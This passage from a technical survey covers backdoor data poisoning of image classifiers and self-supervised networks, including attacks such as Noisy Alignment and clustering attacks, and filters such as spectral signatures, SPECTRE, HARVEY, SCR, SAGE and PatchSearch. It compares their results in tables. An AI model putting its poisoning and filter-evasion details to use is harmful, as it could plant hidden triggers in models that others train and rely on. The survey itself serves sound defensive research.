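(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ].

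The first term matches the object with itself, and the second matches the trigger with itself. The third pulls the trigger and the object together, which is what the attacker needs. Its factor α(1 − α) is largest when the two have equal weight and falls to zero when either one has all the weight. A real network may not mix them this neatly, but the formula predicts that a trigger strong enough to dominate the object will make a poor backdoor.

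Li and colleagues varied the strength of a frequency trigger in training with and without labels. As the trigger grew stronger, the attack success rate without labels climbed to 100% and then dropped quickly, while with labels it climbed and stayed near 100%. They explain that a label connects the poisoned images to the target class whatever the images look like, whereas in unlabelled training only the visible object connects them.

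The same difference appears in the embeddings. Li and colleagues took clean images of the target class and found their nearest neighbours in a pool with equal numbers of poisoned images and images from each class. After MoCo training on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly the same as the share from the target class. After labelled training on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster, even though they had the same label as the clean images of the target class. The training loss was also less useful as a warning sign without labels, because it fell at a similar pace on poisoned and clean images, whereas with labels it fell much faster on the poisoned ones. For the unlabelled case, these comparisons mainly use frequency triggers, so they are weaker evidence about patches.

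### Noisy Alignment

Chen and colleagues' own attack, Noisy Alignment, uses the case that the two-view experiment left open. In its poisoned images, one view is likely to contain the trigger and the other the target object. Chen and colleagues poisoned about 650 images in ImageNet-100, the same number as Saha and colleagues, and reran Saha and colleagues' attack for comparison. The table gives the ASR of both attacks. SimSiam, like BYOL, only pulls views of the same image together, while SimCLR also pushes different images apart.

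| Training method | Saha and colleagues' attack, run again | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| SimSiam | 51.2% | 97.1% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 64.8% |

Clean accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks. Noisy Alignment also had a higher ASR with all four methods on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-100 its ASR still exceeded 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. It evaded PatchSearch in Chen and colleagues' tests as well.

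Another experiment indicates that the attack depends on cropping. When Chen and colleagues required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, the ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. But clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, so part of the effect may come from the network learning less overall. Noisy Alignment's success does not contradict the two-view experiment if the deciding factor is what else the views have in common. Repeating that experiment with the clean view taken from a different photograph of the target class would test this directly.

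Chen and colleagues report a much higher ASR for the older attack on MoCo v2 than the original study did. Their figure was 50.9%, whereas Saha and colleagues' counts give averages of 9% or 12%, depending on the number of labels. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200 and rescaled the embeddings before fitting the classifier. It is unclear whether these changes explain the gap, so comparing results within one study is safer than comparing them between studies.

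Chen and colleagues' results only partly support Saha and colleagues' suspicion that unlabelled training is easier to attack. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised classifier on the older attack's poisoned images, the ASR on ImageNet-100 was 24.8%, lower than for any of the four methods without labels. On CIFAR-10 it was 80.9%, higher than the 40.1% to 69.2% for training without labels.

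It is also unclear how much pushing different images apart during training protects a network. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) argues that this weakens the attack by driving poisoned images away from one another and loosening the link between trigger and class. BYOL, which does not push images apart, was more vulnerable than MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 in both studies. On CIFAR-10, however, the older attack had a lower ASR with BYOL (40.1%) than with MoCo v2 (67.6%).

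### An attack on clustering

In all these attacks, the victim eventually uses labels to fit a classifier. Contrastive clustering skips that step by training a network to embed images and sort them into groups at the same time. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, attacked it with patches of the same type. Each class had its own patch during training, and at test time they pasted the patch of a different class onto the images. They measured clustering accuracy, the share of images whose group matches their true class. The table shows the results for a poisoning rate of 10%.

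| Data set | Clean network, patched images | Poisoned network, ordinary images | Poisoned network, patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 36.5% | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| STL-10 | 74.5% | 76.5% | 10.4% |

The patches hardly affected a clean network, so the damage came from the poisoned training. But the attack was not always well hidden. On ImageNet-Dogs, the poisoned network's accuracy on ordinary images was 11.5 points below the clean network's at one of the four rates tested, and close to normal or higher at the other three.

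This is weaker evidence of a backdoor than the ImageNet-100 results. The poisoning rate is 20 times that of Saha and colleagues' main experiment, and even with 5% of images poisoned, clustering accuracy on ImageNet-10 fell only from 88.9% on ordinary images to 86.8% on patched ones. In the test closest to the earlier attacks, Zhou and colleagues poisoned a single class, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 80.5%. Clustering accuracy also measures general disruption, not how many patched images went to a group the attacker had chosen. The one defence they tried, distillation from a clean network, restored most of the lost accuracy.

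Zhou and colleagues' test of patch size adds to the work on trigger strength because it uses patches rather than frequency patterns. On ImageNet-10, accuracy on patched images was 82.9% with a patch 40 pixels wide, 73.3% with 50 pixels and 79.4% with 60. The middle size lowered accuracy the most, as expected if the network has to learn the trigger and the object together. They suggest that random cropping and colour changes weaken a small patch, while a large one interferes with the object, but they did not test either explanation separately.

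## How do filters find poisoned images in a labelled training set?

In a poisoned training set, the target class contains both clean and poisoned images. The network recognises the clean ones by their object and the poisoned ones mainly by the patch. This difference can show up in the embeddings, the training loss, or a comparison with images the defender knows are clean. Most filters compare images that share a label, so they do not transfer directly to unlabelled data.

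### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed one of the earliest filters that need no trusted images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and runs every training image through it to get an embedding. The defender then groups the embeddings by label and reduces each one to fewer numbers, because distances between points become less informative when the points have very many coordinates. Finally, the defender splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.

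In Chen and colleagues' experiments, k-means separated the poisoned images in a class from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. But it also splits a clean class into two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The quickest way to check whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The defender can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the points. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

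A slower test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images in that cluster. Let l be the number of images the network assigns their given label, and p the number it assigns the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the test marks the cluster as poisoned. When the cluster contains stop signs labelled as speed limits, the new network classifies most of them as stop signs, so the defender also learns which class the poisoned images came from.

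This last test relies on the poisoned images having false labels. In a clean-label attack, the new network would probably classify most images in the poisoned cluster correctly, so the cluster would pass.

The size comparison has a different weakness, because it assumes that poisoned images are the minority in their class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 adds 500 images to a class of 5,000. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, so the same rate adds 1,000 poisoned images to a class of about 500. The clean images then form the smaller cluster.

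Chen and colleagues also suggest that a person look at the clusters. Their program shrinks the images in a cluster and arranges them in a mosaic, or averages them into one picture. For a traffic sign classifier, the mosaic of the cluster labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with Post-it notes on them.

Clustering works only if the network represents poisoned and clean images differently enough. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images, make the two groups hard to separate.

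### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of forming clusters. For one class, let R(xᵢ) be the embedding of image i and R̄ the average embedding. Let v be the direction in which the embeddings vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred embeddings R(xᵢ) − R̄. The score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²,

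the squared distance of the image from the class average, measured along v only. The defender removes the images with the highest scores.

For example, suppose a class in two dimensions has 95 clean images spread evenly over the four points (±1, ±1), so that their average is (0, 0), and 5 poisoned images at (8, 0). The average of all 100 is (0.4, 0). The horizontal variance is 3.99 and the vertical variance is 0.95, so v, the direction of greatest variance, is horizontal. Each poisoned image scores (8 − 0.4)² = 57.8, while the clean images score 0.36 or 1.96. Removing the five highest-scoring images therefore removes all the poisoned images and no clean ones.

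If the poisoned images are at (1, 0) instead, the average becomes (0.05, 0) and v is still horizontal, but each poisoned image scores only 0.90. Half of the clean images also score 0.90 and the other half score 1.10, so the filter would remove clean images first.

Tran and colleagues work out how far apart the two groups must be. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the average clean and average poisoned embedding, the covariance of the class is

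(1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance along the line between the two groups. In the first example it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 64 = 3.04, which is enough to make that line the direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold separates the groups almost completely: less than a fraction ε of the clean images score above it, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones score below it.

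In the example, σ² is 1 and ε is 0.05, so the condition requires a distance of about 11. The filter worked at a distance of 8, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Rare poison is harder to find because halving ε doubles the squared distance the condition requires.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a single pixel, a small X or a small L as the trigger. The poisoned images could be identified from scores computed on one of the network's later layers, but not from scores computed on the raw pixels. The table shows their main attacks with 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the number of clean images in the target class. Attack success here is the share of 1,000 test images from one source class, all with the trigger added, that the network assigned to the target class.

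| Target class | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left, of 250 | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird, other trigger | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat, other trigger | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
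| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter missed the most images where the backdoor was weakest. This makes sense, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger is less likely to give triggered images unusual embeddings. The 57 missed images were too few to plant the backdoor again.

The method also worked when the clean images in a class were more varied. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and poisoned it with cars. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

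Its main practical drawback is that the defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images per class. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because it does not try to identify the target class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 3,750 images, of which at most 250, or 6.7%, are poisoned. Removing them did little harm on this data set, where accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

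Spectral scores are still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies them in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, and flags images whose scores are well above the mean.

### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance, v, may be unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the clean images lie at (±10, ±1), perhaps because some birds are flying and others are perched, and the poisoned images lie at (0, 8). Then v is horizontal, and each clean image scores 100 while each poisoned image scores 0.

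SPECTRE, a 2021 filter, addresses this by whitening the embeddings, or rescaling them so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. Dividing the horizontal coordinates by 10 puts the clean images at (±1, ±1) and leaves the poisoned ones at (0, 8), so the poisoned images again score near 58 and the clean ones below 2. According to *SAGE*, SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of each class with methods that resist outliers, whitens the embeddings, ranks the images by a measure called the QUE score, and removes those with the highest scores.

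The variance estimate must resist outliers. If the defender rescales the example by the variance of all 100 images, including the poisoned ones, every direction ends up with the same variance and none stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this argument for high-dimensional embeddings, where the chance of picking the poisoned direction is very small. It also constructs a case in which filtering without whitening can only increase the poisoned share of the data.

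Estimating the clean covariance this way requires most of the class to be clean. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, which made the test easier. Its average recall was 86% on CIFAR-10 but only 66% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have smaller classes. In one CIFAR-100 attack, poisoned images made up a tenth of the target class, and SPECTRE found them all. Four other attacks added about as many poisoned images as the class had clean ones. SPECTRE's recall was 93% on one of these and between 17% and 27% on the other three. The attacks also used different triggers, which may explain part of the difference in recall.

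### Unusually low loss

In the earlier experiment by Turner and colleagues, mislabelled poisoned images had a high loss because the classifier had learned only from trusted images. If a network is trained on the poisoned set instead, such images have an unusually low loss because the network learns the patch quickly.

Anti-backdoor learning (2021) treats low training loss as a sign that an image is poisoned. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) tests a version that trains a network for 20 passes through the data with a modified loss, then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. The method continues training on the rest, then trains the network to do worse on the images it set aside, which weakens the backdoor. This repair is needed because 1% of the images cannot include all the poison when 10% of the set is poisoned.

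A fixed share is hard to choose, because some clean images are also easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger propose HARVEY, which trains a network to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. It first trains normally for 20 passes through the data, then keeps the half of the images with the lowest loss. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them fall in that half, the poisoning rate rises from 10% in the full set to 20% in that half.

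HARVEY then trains a new network, called the reference model, over 20 rounds. In each round, the program

1. trains the reference model on the current low-loss images for ten passes;
2. trains it for one pass to do worse on the images it currently considers clean;
3. scores the whole training set again and divides it into suspect and clean images;
4. passes the half of the suspect images with the lowest loss to the next round, along with enough images from other classes to keep every class represented.

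With each round, the low-loss images contain more poison, and the reference model learns less about ordinary objects. However, most clean images of the target class also end up among the suspects, because the reference model becomes biased towards that class. HARVEY therefore uses the reference model from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary objects, to recover clean images from the suspects. It then trains the final network on all the images it has marked as clean.

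HARVEY divides the images using a loss of C(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label and C is a constant. An image is suspect if its loss is below C/2, which means that p is above one half. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the usual loss, −log p, with a threshold of 5, made the final network less accurate, and on the patch attack accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.9%. They attribute this to the choice of loss, but much of the difference may come from the threshold. Both losses fall as p rises, so they rank images in the same order. However, −log p equals 5 when p is about 0.7%, so with that threshold an image is suspect even if the network gives its label a probability of only 1%.

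The table shows results for a patch attack with a poisoning rate of 10%. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in all three cases.

| Data set and network | Clean accuracy, no defence | Anti-backdoor learning: clean accuracy, ASR | HARVEY: clean accuracy, ASR | HARVEY: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN16-1 (small) | 89.8% | 82.7%, 4.5% | 89.5%, 1.5% | 100%, 83.0% |
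| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8% | 90.7%, 0.4% | 93.3%, 0.6% | 100%, 55.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0% | 46.3%, 0.0% | 57.8%, 0.0% | 99.99%, 99.5% |

Both methods stop the patch attack, but HARVEY lowers accuracy much less. It also found 99.9% of the poisoned images in a label-consistent attack that poisoned half of one CIFAR-10 class. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with HARVEY reached 93.8% accuracy, about the same as with ordinary training. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

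The high precision on Tiny ImageNet is partly due to the number of poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the target class contains 10,000 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones, so even a filter that removed the entire class would have a precision of about 95%. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also works at lower poisoning rates, but the main tests all use many poisoned images.

DBD, a 2022 method, looks for images with high loss. It first trains a network without labels, then fits a classifier on top. The network should still place a patched frog labelled "bird" near other frogs, so the wrong label should produce a high loss. But DBD always sets aside half of the data, and its success depends on how well the network has learned ordinary objects. In tests against the patch with ResNet-18, its recall was 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

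### SCR: comparison with known clean images

A defender with some trusted images can check whether a suspect image resembles them, but clean images also differ from one another. SCR, the filter by Yang and colleagues, first removes as much of this ordinary variation as it can and then looks for a difference that many images share.

It begins with a network trained on the suspect data and computes embeddings for the suspect images and the clean references. For each suspect image with embedding h, it uses the references h₁, h₂, … that have the same label and finds the weights αⱼ that minimise

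‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²,

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The second term discourages the program from putting all the weight on a few references. The weighted average Σ αⱼhⱼ is the closest imitation of the suspect image that clean images of its class can provide, and the residual

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

is the part they cannot imitate.

In the two-dimensional example, the references at (±10, ±1) enclose a long rectangle. If λ is zero, the best imitation is the nearest point in that rectangle. A clean image inside it has a residual of (0, 0), however far it lies from the average. For the poisoned images at (0, 8), the nearest point is (0, 1) and the residual is (0, 7). SCR therefore works on the elongated class, where the plain spectral score failed. It would not detect a poisoned image whose embedding lay inside the rectangle, because that residual would also be zero.

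A clean image of an unusual bird can also have a large residual, because 30 references cannot cover every such bird. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images in a class share. It models the residuals of each class as a mixture of two round clouds of points, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown position u. It then estimates u and the share of images in each cloud using expectation-maximisation, a standard fitting procedure.

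SCR then divides the length of u for each class by the square root of the number of dimensions. To score a class, it subtracts the median of these values over all classes and divides by their median distance from that median. Only classes that score above 10 go on to the last step, and SCR keeps every image in the others.

Within a flagged class, each image's score is the length of its residual along the direction of u. The clean references set the threshold. SCR reconstructs each reference from the others in its class, scores the result in the same way, and computes the mean m̄ and standard deviation s of these scores. With n references, the threshold is

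m̄ + t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t is a value from Student's t distribution chosen so that about 1% of clean images should exceed the threshold. With 30 references, this is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Yang and colleagues changed one step at a time to see what each contributed. When they replaced the weighted average with the single nearest reference, average recall fell to 18% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two data sets. When they scored images by the total length of the residual instead of its length along u, recall was 70%, 16% and 25%. Without the class comparison, recall barely changed, but the false removal rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. According to them, this happens because SCR fits u to the suspect images themselves, so it can pick up accidental patterns in a clean class.

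The same effect may cause more clean images to be wrongly removed from the target class. SCR removed about 505 clean images in the CIFAR-10 patch attack. If all of them came from the target class, SCR removed about 10% of that class's clean images instead of the intended 1%.

### How SCR compares with eight other filters

The main test of SCR used eight dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. It used nine of these attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because the other three did not reach an ASR of 80% there. Yang and colleagues ran each test ten times with a ResNet-18 and compared SCR with SPECTRE and seven other filters:

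- SCAn splits each embedding into a part for its class and a part for variation that all classes share.
- Beatrix looks for unusual relations between activations, and SAM-Beatrix adds a training method that strengthens the backdoor's traces.
- FLARE combines activations from many layers.
- AGPD uses the gradients of activations.
- PSBD measures how an image's predicted class probabilities change when parts of the network are switched off at random.
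- Confusion Training adds clean images with random labels to make ordinary objects hard to learn, so that the network mostly fits the poison.

SCR's average recall was 99.71% on CIFAR-10, 99.87% on CIFAR-100 and 99.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Its average false removal rates were 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. The best competing method was SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, with a recall of 85.95%, SAM-Beatrix on CIFAR-100, with 68.82%, and Confusion Training on Tiny ImageNet, with 87.00%.

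For the plain BadNets patch, the gap is smaller. Each cell in the table gives recall first and the false removal rate second.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | Tiny ImageNet, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 98.2%, 1.02% | 99.4%, 0.52% | 100%, 0.06% |
| PSBD | 100%, 11.31% | 100%, 1.00% | 93.8%, 11.45% |
| SCAn | Did not find the class | 95.6%, 0.00% | 99.8%, 0.00% |
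| Beatrix | 62.4%, 3.92% | 26.5%, 3.63% | 99.9%, 51.50% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 96.6%, 5.01% | 43.8%, 5.07% | 99.8%, 5.05% |
| FLARE | 7.0%, 0.20% | 88.1%, 0.00% | 100%, 0.00% |
| AGPD | 70.8%, 0.00% | 1.5%, 0.11% | 99.7%, 0.27% |
| Confusion Training | 95.2%, 4.00% | 77.8%, 0.97% | 100%, 0.67% |
| SPECTRE | 94.8%, 0.05% | 82.8%, 0.90% | 50.8%, 0.50% |

PSBD found more of the patched images than SCR on two data sets, but on CIFAR-10 it also removed eleven times as many clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, FLARE matched SCR's recall and removed no clean images. SCR's lowest recall in all 30 tests was against the CIFAR-10 patch attack. SCR's advantage is consistency, since every other filter in the table either had a recall below 95% on at least one data set or failed to find the poisoned class. SCR, Beatrix, FLARE, Confusion Training and SPECTRE all found every poisoned image in Turner and colleagues'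 label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10.

Retraining confirmed the detection results, with an average ASR of 0.54% on CIFAR-10, 0.08% on CIFAR-100 and 0.12% on Tiny ImageNet. Overall accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of a network trained after removing exactly the poisoned images. Target-class accuracy, however, was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than with exact removal, which fits with SCR removing clean images mainly from that class. On the unpoisoned data sets, SCR flagged no classes and removed no images.

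These results depend on having enough reference images and on those images being clean. The default of 30 references per class requires 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Recall levels off at around 30 per class and is lower with very small reference sets. *SAGE* cites earlier work in which five other defences broke down when less than 1% of their trusted set was poisoned.

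SCR also assumes a single target class. If an attacker poisoned most of the classes, the median shift would reflect the poison, and no class would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

The main tests include only attacks with a success rate above 80%. They exclude weaker backdoors, which were harder to detect with the spectral filter. Weaker backdoors are less useful to an attacker, but a defender cannot assume that one with a 50% success rate is harmless.

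### How many of the removed images are poisoned?

A formula shows how precision depends on the poisoning rate ρ, the recall R and the false removal rate F:

precision = ρR / (ρR + (1 − ρ)F).

A filter with a recall of 99.5% and a false removal rate of 2%, roughly SCR's average performance on CIFAR-10, would remove about 498 of the 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. It would also remove 990 of the 49,500 clean images, so its precision would be 498/1,488, or about one third.

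The same filter would have a precision of 85% with 5,000 poisoned images and 5% with 50, so precision figures can't be compared between attacks of different sizes. HARVEY's 55.7% precision on CIFAR-10 was measured with 10% of the images poisoned and corresponds to a false removal rate of about 8.8%. If the false removal rate stayed the same with only 1% poisoned, HARVEY's precision would be about 10%.

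Losing 990 clean images from 50,000 matters little if they are spread over all classes, but if they all come from one CIFAR-10 class, that class loses about a fifth of its images. The false removal rate for the whole set is the same in both cases, so a defender should also check how many images each class has lost and how accurate the retrained network is on each class.

### SAGE: learning from a few confirmed poisoned images

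The other filters are designed for a defender who has not identified any poisoned images. *SAGE* considers a defender who has inspected a few images and confirmed that some are poisoned. In the default CIFAR-10 setup, this defender has 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

Two examples are too few to train a classifier. *SAGE* instead trains a network on a separate data set, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It uses this network to compare each suspect image with the 22 verified ones. The score is

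Σ exp(τ · simⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · simⱼ),

where simⱼ is the cosine similarity between the suspect image and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ sets how much more the closest images count. The filter removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

For example, let τ be 13, about the value learned in one set of training runs. If a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones, each poisoned example counts about 49 times as much as a clean one. The score is 0.83, and the filter removes the image. If the similarity to the clean examples is 0.8 instead, the score is 0.27, and the filter keeps the image. With so few poisoned examples, a suspect image must be clearly more similar to them than to the clean ones to be removed.

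The hardest patch attack in these tests was Wicked-BadNets, a clean-label attack that uses the BadNets trigger but selects which images of the target class to poison to make the attack more effective. It poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results after retraining.

| Filter | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Activation clustering | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 89.6% | 94.3% |
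| Confusion Training | 80.7% | 94.8% |
| *SAGE* | 27.2% | 94.9% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE barely affected the attack. FLARE reduced the ASR to 7.0% but caused the severe loss of accuracy described earlier. *SAGE* avoided that loss and reduced the ASR much more than the first two filters did, although the model still assigned more than a quarter of triggered images to the target class.

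Activation clustering, an older filter, was more effective than *SAGE* against Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a trigger optimised to resemble the target class. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 91.2% to 4.3%, while *SAGE* reduced it to 13.1%. However, activation clustering resulted in lower clean accuracy, 90.2% compared with 92.8%.

The choice of verified clean images also affects how many clean images the filter removes. In tests on clean-label attacks without a trigger, the filter removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified images included the same number from each class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random from the training set.

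The approach depends on the confirmed poisoned images resembling the other poisoned images. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, but *SAGE* does not test attacks designed to evade the approach and leaves this to future work. *SAGE* also does not compare the approach directly with SCR, whose main test covered twelve attacks but not Wicked-BadNets.

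## How does PatchSearch find poisoned images without labels?

Activation clustering and most other filters for labelled data compare images within a class, but an unlabelled collection has no classes. Finding the part of an image that most influences the network is also harder, because the usual tools start from a class score, which a self-supervised network does not produce.

PatchSearch, the filter by Tejankar and colleagues, clusters the training images and treats each cluster as a class. It then looks for small regions that, like a trigger, strongly affect the network's output in any image. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) still lists PatchSearch as a defence against patch backdoors for people without trusted data.

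### SentiNet: testing a region on other images

The idea of cutting out a suspicious region and pasting it on other images comes from *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), which protects a classifier that has already been trained. When a new image arrives, SentiNet finds the region that contributes most to the classifier's answer and pastes it on about 100 test images known to be harmless. If many of them get the same answer as the new image, the region is probably a trigger. A dog's face may contribute just as much to the answer "dog", but pasting a small one on a picture of a bus will rarely change the answer to "dog".

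A large region can also cause errors by hiding the object beneath it. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content. If the classifier remains confident with the noise but gives the wrong answer with the original content, the content must be causing the error.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on Gu and colleagues' street sign network, with a yellow flower as the trigger. It detected 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 ordinary stop signs. On a face recognition network with a planted trigger, it detected 365 of 368 attacks. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on street signs to that network's less precise maps of influential regions.

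PatchSearch uses the same test but needs neither a labelled classifier nor trusted test images. It also runs before the final model is trained, whereas SentiNet has to check every image that the finished classifier receives. Like SentiNet, *DEFUSE* (2026) checks incoming images, but it is designed for self-supervised networks. It uses public image generators to reconstruct an image from its embedding and checks whether the reconstruction has the same content as the original.

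### Clusters in place of classes

The defender first trains a self-supervised network on the whole suspect data set and computes an embedding for every training image. The defender then uses k-means to group the embeddings into clusters, 1,000 by default. For ImageNet-100, which has 127,000 images, this gives an average of 127 images per cluster and about ten clusters per class.

Tejankar and colleagues expect the poisoned images to end up in the same clusters, because a backdoored network gives similar embeddings to images that contain the trigger. The main attack uses 650 poisoned images, enough to fill about five clusters of average size.

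The cluster centres then serve as the weights of a classifier. For an image with embedding f(x) and a cluster with centre μ, the score is the cosine similarity

y = f(x)·μ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖μ‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. An ordinary linear classifier also multiplies an embedding by a list of weights for each class, so methods that explain a classifier's answer can explain a cluster assignment too. The clusters do not have to match categories that a person would recognise.

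### Finding the influential region with Grad-CAM

PatchSearch and SentiNet both locate the influential region with Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method developed to explain the decisions of convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly a particular feature, such as fur or a wheel, appears at each position in the image.

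Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature matters for the score y. If Aᵏ is feature map k and Z is the number of positions in the grid, the weight of that feature is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all positions (i, j). Each term is the rate at which the score would rise if the feature became slightly stronger at that position. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative values with zero:

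heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).

High values mark the parts of the image that raise the score most.

Suppose there are only two features on a 2×2 grid. One responds to the trigger's coloured squares and is 4 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to grass and is 2 in both top cells and 0 elsewhere. With weights of 0.5 for the first feature and −0.1 for the second, the weighted sum is 2 in the bottom right cell, −0.2 in both top cells and 0 in the bottom left. Negative values are set to zero, so the heatmap is zero everywhere except where the trigger is.

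Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any differentiable output of the network. PatchSearch uses the image's similarity to the centre of its own cluster as that output. It then cuts out the w×w square with the highest heatmap values as the image's candidate trigger. The default w is 60 pixels, slightly more than the 50-pixel triggers in the main tests. Every image has a candidate trigger, but in a clean image it is usually part of the object, such as a dog's muzzle.

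If the heatmap misses the trigger in a poisoned image, the later steps will test the wrong region. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, consider this a serious weakness. Their filter, PoisonCAM, follows most of PatchSearch's steps but replaces Grad-CAM with a more direct test. It blacks out randomly placed squares, one at a time, and records which squares move the image to another cluster or further from its centre. They ran both filters on ImageNet-100 with Rottweiler as the target class and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Of the 20 patches that PatchSearch ranked highest, 10% were triggers, compared with 95% for PoisonCAM.

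Tejankar and colleagues report a very different result for the same class and poisoning rate. In their test with a vision transformer, all of PatchSearch's top 20 images were poisoned. They counted poisoned images, while Qian and colleagues counted patches that showed the trigger. This difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because a patch without the trigger should rarely score highly. Whatever the cause, PatchSearch's accuracy depends on the experimental set-up.

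An attacker might also try to design a patch that Grad-CAM does not highlight. Chou and colleagues optimised patches to fool a classifier without being highlighted, and at best about 10% succeeded. Their classifier had no backdoor, so the result is only indirect evidence about triggers planted through training data.

### The poison score

To measure how much a candidate trigger behaves like a real one, PatchSearch pastes it on a fixed collection of images called the flip set and counts how many of them move to the cluster it came from. If tᵢ is the candidate trigger of image xᵢ, and C gives an image's cluster, the poison score of xᵢ is

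score(xᵢ) = the number of images z in the flip set with C(z) ≠ C(xᵢ) and C(z with tᵢ pasted on) = C(xᵢ).

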